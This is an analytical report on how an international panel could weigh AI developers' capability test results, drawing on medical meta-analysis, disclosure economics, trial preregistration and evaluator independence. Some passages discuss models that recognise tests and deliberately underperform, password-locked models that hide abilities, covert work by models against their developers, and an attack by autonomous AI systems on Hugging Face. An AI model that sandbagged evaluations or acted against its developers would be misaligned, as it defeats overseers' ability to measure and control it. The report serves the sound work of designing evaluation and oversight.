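Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Without the injection, some of these women develop antibodies that can harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and several compared treated women with women from earlier years. Four assessors read each study and asked what effect a given flaw might have produced even if the injection did nothing. Each assessor marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain that effect as not.

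The adjustment changed the injection's estimated benefit by only about 10%, and the injection still looked effective, but the variance of the estimate nearly tripled. The largest study lost the most precision. Allowing for one class of bias almost doubled its standard error, leaving it with as much information as a study with about a quarter of the cases.

A panel could ask its assessors a similar question: if the model's true score were 45, what might this developer's set-up have produced? The work is manageable. For each medical study, one person spent at least three hours on a checklist, and the assessors then needed about two hours each. For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues recommend that the interested parties approve the assessors beforehand and that the checklists and ranges become public afterwards. They also recommend that assessors judge the flaws without knowing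 the results where possible. Here, an assessor who has seen the outside team's 45 may decide that the developer's test must have been bad.

The method doesn't deal with missing studies, and Turner and colleagues say researchers should address selective reporting before using it. The panel would therefore still need the full record of the developer's tests.

### More tests from one source

The developer might respond to a heavy discount by running its test many more times. This reduces the error from chance but not a bias that all the runs share, such as the lack of a debugging tool. For the average of *n* such tests,

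variance = se²/*n* + τ².

With a standard error of 2 and a τ of 6, the total uncertainty is 6.3 points after one test, 6.1 after four and 6.0 after a hundred. Even a million tests would give the developer's result a weight of only 1/36, or 0.028, compared with 0.04 for the outside team's single imprecise test. Medical statisticians have found the same limit. Turner and colleagues describe a model in which adding more low-quality studies can't make up for uncertainty about their average bias. They also expect biases to be similar across trials. Their own method ignores this similarity, so they think it discounts weak studies too little.

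Repeated "below" reports can become less reassuring as they accumulate. If the developer with a 50% chance of slanting slants either every test or none, the probability that the model is over is 39% after one "below", 36% after two and 43% after ten. An honest test gives a false "above" 10% of the time, so ten honest tests of a safe model would usually produce at least one. This assumes that the tests err independently, but the panel should still ask why a developer's tests never come back "above".

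State A's report also adds little if its laboratory only reviewed the developer's logs. D'Agostini's example of superfluous evidence is hearing that a die landed on an even number after learning that it landed on two.

To reduce τ, someone has to change the choices that all the developer's tests share. Suppose the panel's experts rerun the test with the missing tool. If the score rises only from 30 to 32, leaving out the tool made little difference, but if it rises to 50, the experts can use the new score instead of the developer's.

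### What silence reveals

So far the developer has always reported something, but it might report nothing. Two papers from 1981 suggest that silence should worry the panel a great deal.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on a box, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label must be empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague and so reveals the number. By the same reasoning, if a developer can prove its model's score but says only that it is "under 50%", the panel should assume 49%, because a developer with a score of 20% would have said so.

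Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but not falsify them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by showing everything. If the buyer can take in only a few items, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A panel with time for only five of the developer's forty tests should expect the developer to show it the five most reassuring.

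These results depend on strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers can check every statement at no cost and know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that the argument fails when a party may have no evidence, because nobody can prove that they have nothing more to show. A developer with an alarming result can then withhold it and look like one that never ran the test.

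Suppose the panel starts from even odds that the model is over the threshold, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer ran a test that would reveal the truth. Suppose also that the developer would publish a good result and withhold a bad one. The developer is then certain to stay silent if the model is over the threshold, and has a 40% chance of staying silent if it isn't, so silence raises the probability that the model is over to 1/1.4, or 71%. If the panel knew that the test had taken place, silence would prove that the model was over. If the chance of a test was only 20%, silence would raise the probability to 56%. The strength of an adverse inference therefore depends on how good the panel's grounds are for believing that the evidence exists. A treaty that required developers to test would make silence much more informative.

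A party may also stay silent because disclosure would do harm. Transcripts of a successful cyberattack could help criminals, and test software may contain business secrets. Suppose that a developer's evidence could fall anywhere from 0 (alarming) to 100 (completely reassuring), with every value equally likely, and that disclosing it harms the developer as much as losing 10 points. Developers below 20 will then keep quiet, because the panel will value their silence at 10, the average for that group, and disclosure would leave them with less. If the harm is equivalent to 30 points, everyone below 60 keeps quiet, including some with fairly reassuring evidence. Letting the panel read the evidence in private would reduce the harm and make a continued refusal look worse.

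Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both exceptions as one, since having nothing to show is like facing an infinite cost of disclosure. They prove that if disastrous results are common enough, silence looks so bad that even firms with poor news disclose it despite the cost. They also examined company earnings forecasts and found a substantial share of bad news, which the classic models would rule out. They explain this by proposing that disclosure costs vary from firm to firm and that outsiders can't see them. The panel faces the same difficulty, because it won't know how much a developer's secrets are worth.

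The size of the discount also depends on whether the evidence is dated. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that a party may hold back favorable undated evidence so that it looks recent when released later. A developer could likewise save a reassuring test of an old version and release it later as if it were new.

Having two opposed states should help, but State B can reveal only what it has, and the developer holds the model. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise an older result that everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Here, State A wants a low score known and State B a high one. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties is generally not enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A well-informed judge who understands what each party wants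 may not need the competition. When disclosure is costly, an extra party can even leave the judge worse off, according to Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, because each side has less reason to disclose if it expects the other's evidence to persuade the judge.

### Nobody knows the inputs

The obvious objection is that the panel would be making up these numbers. Measuring how often a test wrongly places a model below the threshold would require many models known to be above it, and hardly any exist. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that people discovered only after the system's release.

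Medicine has better evidence for setting a discount. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* cites a study of 228 meta-analyses in which poor randomisation and a lack of blinding were associated with an average exaggeration of about 10%. The measured gaps between AI developers and outsiders can't replace such a figure, because they mostly concern scores that developers want to be high. Statisticians can also estimate the chance of bias from the results themselves. *A Bias‐Corrected Bayesian Nonparametric Model for Combining Studies With Varying Quality* labels each study as biased or unbiased and calculates how likely each label is. But it starts by giving every study the same chance of bias, and the panel already knows that its four sources have different interests. Four reports are also far too few for this method.

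Rough inputs matter less when the evidence is strong. D'Agostini shows that with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, two people whose starting odds differ by a factor of 100 reach probabilities of 99.90% and 99.999%, which are the same answer for most purposes. The panel's evidence is much weaker. After a "below" report from an honest developer, two members whose starting odds differed by the same factor would put the chance that the model is over at 2% and 69%. A single figure from the panel would therefore hide how much of it came from the panel's assumptions.

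The panel can instead ask how large the bias would have to be to change the decision. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* does this for medical recommendations. In the pooling example, the combined score crosses 35 once τ exceeds about 2.9 points. The panel only has to decide whether the developer's choices could plausibly have moved the score by 3 points, not whether τ is 5 or 8, and a change of harness alone can move scores by far more than 3 points. The panel may also find that the conclusion is fragile. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) works through a case where the likelihood ratio is 20.67 and the required ratio is 20, so the slightest tendency to find evidence on one side would undo the result.

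Another option is to report a range. *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* (Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues, 2022) puts bounds on the bias when nobody can justify a single figure. If the panel can agree only that τ lies between 3 and 10 points, the pooled score lies between 35 and 42, which is at or above the threshold throughout. The outside team's figures need the same treatment. If its result might also be off by 5 points, the pooled score in the original example drops from 39 to 37.

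Assessors may disagree about the ranges too. In the Rhesus example, the odds ratio varied only from 0.25 to 0.31, depending on whose judgements were used. That is encouraging, but the four assessors had written the paper together. Assessors nominated by State A and State B would probably disagree more, and the panel should then show the result under each set of judgements rather than average them.

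### When developers know the discount

Developers can change what they report in response to a discount, whereas a 1984 medical trial was finished before statisticians decided how much weight to give it. Suppose the panel announces that it will add 5 points to every developer's score. If a developer with a true score of 40 reports 40, the panel will treat it as a 45. If it puts less effort into elicitation and reports 35, the panel will treat it as a 40. The rule penalizes honest developers and gives the others a reason to understate by at least 5 points, after which the panel will want to add more.

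Similarly, if the panel assumes a 50% chance that a yes-or-no report is slanted, an honest developer gets no more credit than a dishonest one, and some honest developers may stop making the effort.

A steep discount can also remove the developer's reason to test. Suppose the panel clears a model only if the probability that it is over the threshold is 25% or lower. A "below" report with no discount lowers that probability to 18%, so the panel clears the model. If the panel assumes more than a 13% chance of slanting, the probability stays above 25% and the panel doesn't clear it. The developer then gains nothing from a "below" and would be hurt by an "above", so it is better off not testing. The panel would also lose the "above" reports, which were the developer's most credible evidence.

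The panel can reduce both problems by basing the discount on how the test was run rather than on which developer ran it. If a developer lets outsiders watch its tests and read the logs, and the panel lowers its estimate of the chance of slanting from 50% to 10%, a "below" report brings the probability to 24% and the panel clears the model. The developer then has a reason to test openly. The panel also has to treat silence more harshly than a discounted report, or developers will choose not to report.

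### Fixed presumptions and the burden of proof

A treaty could avoid case-by-case estimates by fixing the weights in advance. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that weights studies only by their design. Randomised trials get a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries get 0.5, and case series, which describe a group of patients without a comparison group, get 0.2. An AI version might give 1 to third-party tests, 0.5 to tests by hired contractors and 0.2 to the developer's own tests.

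Fixed weights are predictable and easy to apply, and lawyers can't argue about them in every case. But a single weight for developers would discount a developer's admission that its model is above a capability threshold as much as its claim that the model is below. Turner and colleagues likewise criticise quality scores in medicine for ignoring the direction of the bias. A better presumption would accept a developer's "above" result unless the developer can show a mistake, and treat its "below" result as unproven until somebody has repeated the test. Even that would be hard on a careful developer, unless it could overturn the presumption by showing how it ran the test.

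The treaty could also specify who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which may matter more than the size of the discount. In the first example, any chance of slanting above 13% leaves the probability that the model is over the threshold between 25% and 50%. The developer wins across that whole range if State B has to show that the model is more likely than not over the threshold, but loses if the developer has to bring the probability down to 25%. Either way, the panel doesn't have to decide whether the chance of slanting is 20% or 90%.

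The 25% would come from the cost of mistakes. If failing to restrict a dangerous model does three times as much harm as restricting a safe one, the panel minimises expected harm by restricting whenever the probability exceeds

1 / (1 + 3) = 25%.

Economists agree more than one might expect that simple rules can work with interested parties. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, found that an arbitrator hearing two interested parties can sometimes use a simple rule based on how likely the possible facts were initially, even when a party's silence doesn't reveal everything. *Preponderance of Evidence* argues that the ordinary "more likely than not" standard gives people the strongest incentive to avoid causing harm, even if the parties have unequal access to the evidence and may distort it. That result concerns accidents and ignores the cost of litigation, which could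 be large in a dispute over AI.

If the burden of proof is on the developer, a rival state could force expensive tests just by making an accusation, and a low score still couldn't prove that the model lacks an ability. The treaty could instead leave the burden with State B until it produces at least one successful attack that the panel's experts can repeat. The developer would then have to show that the success was a fluke or that the model had help.

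## Does registering a test in advance make it trustworthy?

The developer in the treaty case could avoid part of the discount by preregistering its test, which means recording the test plan and the rule for interpreting the result before running the test. If the panel held a dated copy of the plan, it could check that the developer hadn't cut the number of attempts or raised the passing mark after an alarming score. But registering a weak test doesn't make it stronger, and experience in medicine suggests that researchers often depart from their plans when nobody checks.

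### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, illustrates how much freedom a tester has without a plan. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates, using 2,430 versions of the experiment that differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported that models are swayed much as people are, that they aren't swayed at all, or that they are swayed in the opposite direction.

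Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments has entries for the exact model version and prompts, the limits on time and retries, and a rule for handling refused or garbled answers. A capability test also needs a score that would count as crossing the threshold. For the treaty case, the entries might look like this.

| What to fix | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
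| Model | "Our latest model" | One identified version, with its cyber safeguards off |
| Tasks | "A range of network attacks" | A numbered set of 40 tasks |
| Elicitation | "Reasonable effort" | Named tools, full prompts, a computing budget and six weeks of preparation |
| Attempts | "Several" | Ten per task, all of which count |
| Exclusions | "Invalid runs" | Server crashes only, each rerun once; refusals reported separately |
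| Threshold | "Strong performance" | Unaided, complete attacks on at least two hardened networks |

The number of attempts can largely determine the result before the test begins. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at an attack, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success is 5% with one attempt, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. A developer that registers one attempt per task, and follows that plan, will probably get a reassuring result even from a model capable of carrying out the attack.

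### How registration became compulsory in medicine

A 1997 US law created a public registry of clinical trials, but registration remained largely voluntary for years. In September 2004 the editors of 11 medical journals announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. Their statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), applied this rule to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 and gave older trials until 13 September 2005 to register. Each entry had to include the hypothesis, the treatments, the main and secondary outcomes, the planned number of patients and the funder.

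The editors expected companies to object that registration would cause delay and reveal their plans to competitors. They answered that greater public confidence would make up for both. AI developers could raise the same objections, and could add that a detailed plan for a cyberattack test might help attackers.

In 2007, Congress widened the legal duty to register and also required sponsors to post summary results. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, detailed regulations took effect in January 2017, but most studies in the registry fall outside them. Early safety trials and behavioural studies, for example, are exempt.

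### Did the results change?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It compares trials published before 2000 with those published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

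| Result on the main outcome | Before 2000, unregistered | From 2000, registered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been able to choose the main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

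However, other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new treatment less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Tougher comparisons don't explain the drop, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Kaplan and Irvin also doubted that researchers had run out of good drugs, since nearly all the trials tested treatments that others had already studied.

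The outcomes the trials measured also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are usually easier to improve than survival. But the gap remains among trials that mainly counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, where roughly 7 of 14 early trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

Registration probably accounts for some of the drop, but nobody can say how much. Vaccaro cites behavioural science studies in which preregistered work also reported smaller effects and more null results. That evidence has a similar weakness, because researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful in other ways.

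### Switching outcomes after registering

Registration lets readers catch researchers who change which outcomes they report, but only if someone compares the published paper with the plan made before the trial began. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned main outcomes and 450 of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without telling readers they weren't planned. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether each switch made the treatment look better, and some switches probably didn't change the trial's conclusion. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, eight of which checked how switching affected statistical significance. In those eight,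 switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people who oversee registries. The *New England Journal*'s editors said that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

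Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". They had a point, because a plan can be mistaken, but the team had allowed for this by accepting any changed outcome declared in the paper. A treaty panel could likewise let testers depart from their plan if they say so and explain why.

Many sponsors still don't report their results. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be subject to the reporting law had no results in the registry. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* notes that it had imposed no such fines in the previous five years. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026)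 reports that the agency sent formal letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. Sponsors that do report tend to be late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to post results exceeded the legal limit of one year.

The law still seems to have some effect, even though the regulator rarely punishes anyone. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that 46% of the 1,091 trials it covers had summary results in the registry, and cites a figure of 77% for trials that federal reporting rules cover. Other differences between the two groups of trials may explain part of the gap.

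A registry at least shows which registered tests have no reported results. If an AI developer runs a test without registering it and doesn't report the result, the panel may never learn that a result is missing.

### Registration in AI

AI researchers have been slower to adopt preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, observed that AI research venues didn't require it, although NeurIPS, a leading conference, had held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. They also cite a survey in which researchers who had preregistered their work reported more stress and longer projects but still recommended it.

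STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, calls for developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full marks, the report must also say whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that answered "no" would still satisfy the rule as worded, because STREAM grades how much a report discloses, not the quality of the test.

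McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the rule with a hypothetical developer. Before testing, the developer tells the British and American institutes that it will raise its model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by 30 percentage points or more. With that rule on file, a panel could tell within minutes whether the developer had followed it.

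Some testers have taken steps toward registering their tests in advance. CAISI says it chose its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, and Anthropic gives the score it considers notable on each of its automated biology tests. But outsiders who first see a test or cut-off alongside the result can't tell when the tester chose it. They need a dated copy that the tester could not have altered.

### Testing a plan on a model that doesn't exist yet

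In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tried out a strict form of preregistration. It is meant to stop researchers who analyse data with a language model from changing the prompt or settings until they get the finding they want. Researchers register the whole procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They can't tune the prompt to that model in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

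Thomas and colleagues used two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether AI had written any of 100 reviews of scientific papers. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was 0%. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two days had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time. They prepared 11 set-ups for each question and counted a false finding whenever a model's answer was at least 3 percentage points above the truth.

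The researchers finalized the plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, from four companies, false findings did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. When the researchers added a real effect to the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat on the same model did.

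The 73% of false diary findings that disappeared on the next model is close to what luck alone would produce. About 24% of all the usable diary results crossed the 3-point line, so if crossing it were pure luck, about 76% of the false findings would have disappeared. For the reviews, luck alone would have removed about 88%, but 74% disappeared, so some set-ups there probably had a real influence that carried over to later models.

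In the earlier formula for a test score, *S* = *C* − *g* + *e*, testing a new model gives a new draw of luck, *e*, but doesn't remove *g*, the part of the model's ability that the testers failed to draw out. If a developer registers a set-up without a debugging tool, the lack of that tool will hold back the next model as well. In a threshold dispute, registration therefore protects the panel better against a lucky score than against a weak test.

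The panel also can't wait for another model, because its question is about this one. A developer could still use the idea by preparing its set-up on the current model and registering the plan while the next one is in training. The plan would have to allow for new tools and prompts, since a set-up designed for an old model may understate what a stronger one can do.

### Ways around a registered plan

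The simplest way to cheat is to run the test privately and register it afterwards, which is far easier with a quick AI test than with a drug trial. Vaccaro quotes researchers who write that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because a researcher can try many versions without anyone knowing.

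Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. A dishonest developer could lie about both. The treaty could require automatic logs of every run, including preparatory ones, with copies sent to an outside body each day. The logs would be expensive to store and read, and they would contain business secrets. The treaty shouldn't ban preparatory runs, because testers use them to learn how to get a model's best performance.

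Time-stamped commitments take much less work. A developer that wants to keep its plan private can publish a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a document. Changing a single comma gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind for AI models that grade other models' answers. Before the grader learns whose answer it was grading, it publishes a hash of its score combined with a secret random value. The secret value stops others from finding the score by hashing every possible score.

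A hash proves only that the document existed by a certain date. The developer might have run the test the day before, or published hashes of many plans intending to open only one. Opening only one would mislead the panel just as reporting only the lowest of ten scores would. So all plans should go into a single numbered register, which opens every plan for a model on a fixed date. One of the medical trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had three different sets of planned outcomes across two registries and a protocol.

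The panel could also assume that a registered test with no reported result went badly for whoever registered it. This would give sponsors a stronger reason to report than the FDA's reminders do. But it would be unfair to a developer that had cancelled the model or lost its servers, so the rules should let testers withdraw a plan before they see any scores.

A registered test can still be badly chosen. The developer could register tasks too hard for any current model, and State B could register tasks that any model can complete. To prevent this, the panel's experts could approve the plan and try the tasks on older models whose abilities are well known. Vaccaro's template allows adjustments at this stage if the plan states them in advance, such as switching to harder tasks when pilot scores exceed 90%. Approval takes time, and the experts may disagree about how well defended a "hardened" network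 must be, but it is better for them to have that argument before anyone knows the score.

Finally, a developer that knows the tasks can train on them. Training usually raises a score, but a developer whose model is near a threshold could train it to fail. An independent body could write the tasks, publish their hash when the developer registers its plan, and keep them secret until the day of the test. The hash would stop that body from swapping the tasks unnoticed. The developer would get practice tasks of the same kind so it could prepare suitable tools and prompts.

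Sealed tasks are expensive because a set may be usable only once if the model runs on the developer's own computers, where staff can read everything. The developer also can't check the tasks for mistakes beforehand. Even carefully written tasks can contain errors, as FrontierMath's did, so both sides should be able to challenge individual tasks afterwards. Sealing also doesn't reveal whether somebody has trained the model to do badly at cyberattacks in general. To detect that, the panel would need outsiders with enough access to examine the model itself.

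### When there was no time to register

Suppose State B's ministry learns that criminals are using the model to attack hospitals, and tests the model overnight. Nobody would want the ministry to wait weeks for the panel to approve a plan. Vaccaro suggests labelling unregistered work as exploratory and confirming any surprising result with a registered test. The panel could treat the ministry's test the same way, accepting the result as grounds for a short restriction that would lapse unless a registered repeat confirmed the finding within, say, 30 days.

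The missing plan matters less when a test finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none. If the transcripts show that the model broke into a hardened network by itself, the panel doesn't need a plan to know that it happened. It does need the number of attempts, because one success in ten means something different from one in ten thousand. A "below threshold" result depends much more on choices that a plan would have fixed, such as the tools, the time limit and the stopping point. An urgent, unregistered test that finds nothing should therefore barely change the panel's view.

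Even an urgent test should have a plan, since a tester needs only a few minutes to write down the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts and the deciding score, and can send the panel a hash of that page before starting. Testers had nowhere to register tests that predate the treaty. The medical editors let researchers register older trials late, but a late entry can't show that the plan came before the results. For an old test, the panel would have to rely on dated internal documents and the run logs, or have someone repeat the test under a registered plan.

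## What makes outside testing independent enough to rely on?

A registered plan is of limited use if only the developer's own staff can carry it out, so the panel in the dispute between State A and State B will want somebody else to run the test. Even a tester who takes no money from the company may depend on it for the model, the computers and permission to publish. The panel should therefore ask separately who chose the tester, who paid, what access and how much time the tester had, and who controlled publication.

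*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* suggests what happens when only some of these conditions hold. It sorted twelve African AI evaluation projects by who designed the test and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it. Teams that controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence. If a supplier can withdraw the resources at will, the team has a reason to avoid findings the supplier would dislike.

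The same paper covers joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model, which was done by the institutes that led each exercise. A panel that saw Kenyan co-authors on the report might count Kenya as another country that had confirmed the result, when its staff may never have been able to check it.

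### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on who should choose and pay the tester comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid itself. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They put 233 of them, picked at random, under a new system:

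- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no say over the money.
- Other technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit. If the scores developers report on dangerous-capability tests ever cluster just below a treaty's threshold, a panel should be suspicious of them too.

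About 29% of readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant as compliant. The new system cut that to roughly 6%. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from finding more honest auditors.

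Most of the changes came together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Back-checks are probably the easiest to copy, because a few of them go a long way. If a tester misreports 29% of its results and somebody reliably repeats five chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false result is

1 − 0.71⁵ ≈ 82%.

With ten repeats it is 97%.

Gujarat had enough auditors for random assignment to work, whereas few organisations can test a leading AI model for cyberattack skills. False readings were also easier to expose in Gujarat, because an engineer can measure a chimney again and get a different number. Repeating a weak AI test exactly will produce the same low score, so people who check an AI test need permission to change the prompts, tools and time limit, as well as to rerun the original.

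### What each kind of access can show

A tester needs much less access to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one.

| Access | What the tester can do with it | What it can establish about a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary queries to the released product | Try what any customer could try | A success shows that the public can get the dangerous result; a failure may only mean that the safeguards worked |
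| A version without safeguards, plus tools and computing power | Measure the ability itself | A success can put the model above the threshold; repeated failures with strong set-ups support "below" |
| The model's raw reasoning and inner workings, and permission to train it further | Look for signs that the model held back, and try to bring out hidden ability | Makes a "below" result more convincing |
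| Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training | Compare versions | Can show that an earlier or unreleased version is over the threshold, or that training suppressed an ability |
| Internal records and conversations with staff | Look for unreported runs, early stopping and private doubts | Can refute a claim that the developer reported everything, but seldom shows by itself what the model can do |

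Even with a version free of safeguards, a short visit may prove little. Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts at an attack and they all fail. The highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After ten failures, *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, could still be as high as 26%. It takes about 100 failures to bring that upper limit down to 3% and about 300 to bring it down to 1%. If each attempt takes a day of computing, an outsider with two weeks and a small budget can't run nearly that many. Kalkar and colleagues list "razor-thin" deadlines among the barriers outside evaluators have faced. The calculation also applies only to the tester's set-up, and someone with a better one might succeed on the first attempt.

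Failures mean even less if the model recognised the test and held back. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *All Governances Papers* that outsiders need deeper access for this reason. Permission to train the model further can help. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. But these models hid the ability because researchers had trained them to, and a model that resisted further training might be harder to unlock.

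It also matters which version of a model outsiders test. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If the treaty covers models that a company uses internally, a test of the released version may not answer the panel's question.

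Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the best current audits to be at the lowest level and the top two levels not yet feasible. A panel that required auditors to rule out such deception would therefore have to reject every outside report.

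### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | Subject | Scale and reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
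| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
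| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

These assignments mostly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. None involves repeating OpenAI's tests for a dangerous level of cyber or biological skill, so a panel couldn't cite a favourable report from this programme as confirmation that a model is below a cyber threshold. OpenAI's older arrangements come closer to providing that kind of confirmation. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams that tested GPT-5 with their own methods, including on cyberattack skills and planning laboratory work.

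The November agreements are still worth studying closely because the assessors have published many of the terms. OpenAI picked the organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who enters its offices, but the power to approve team members also lets it keep out a researcher it finds troublesome.

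Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and office space. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with raw reasoning, past transcripts and some internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

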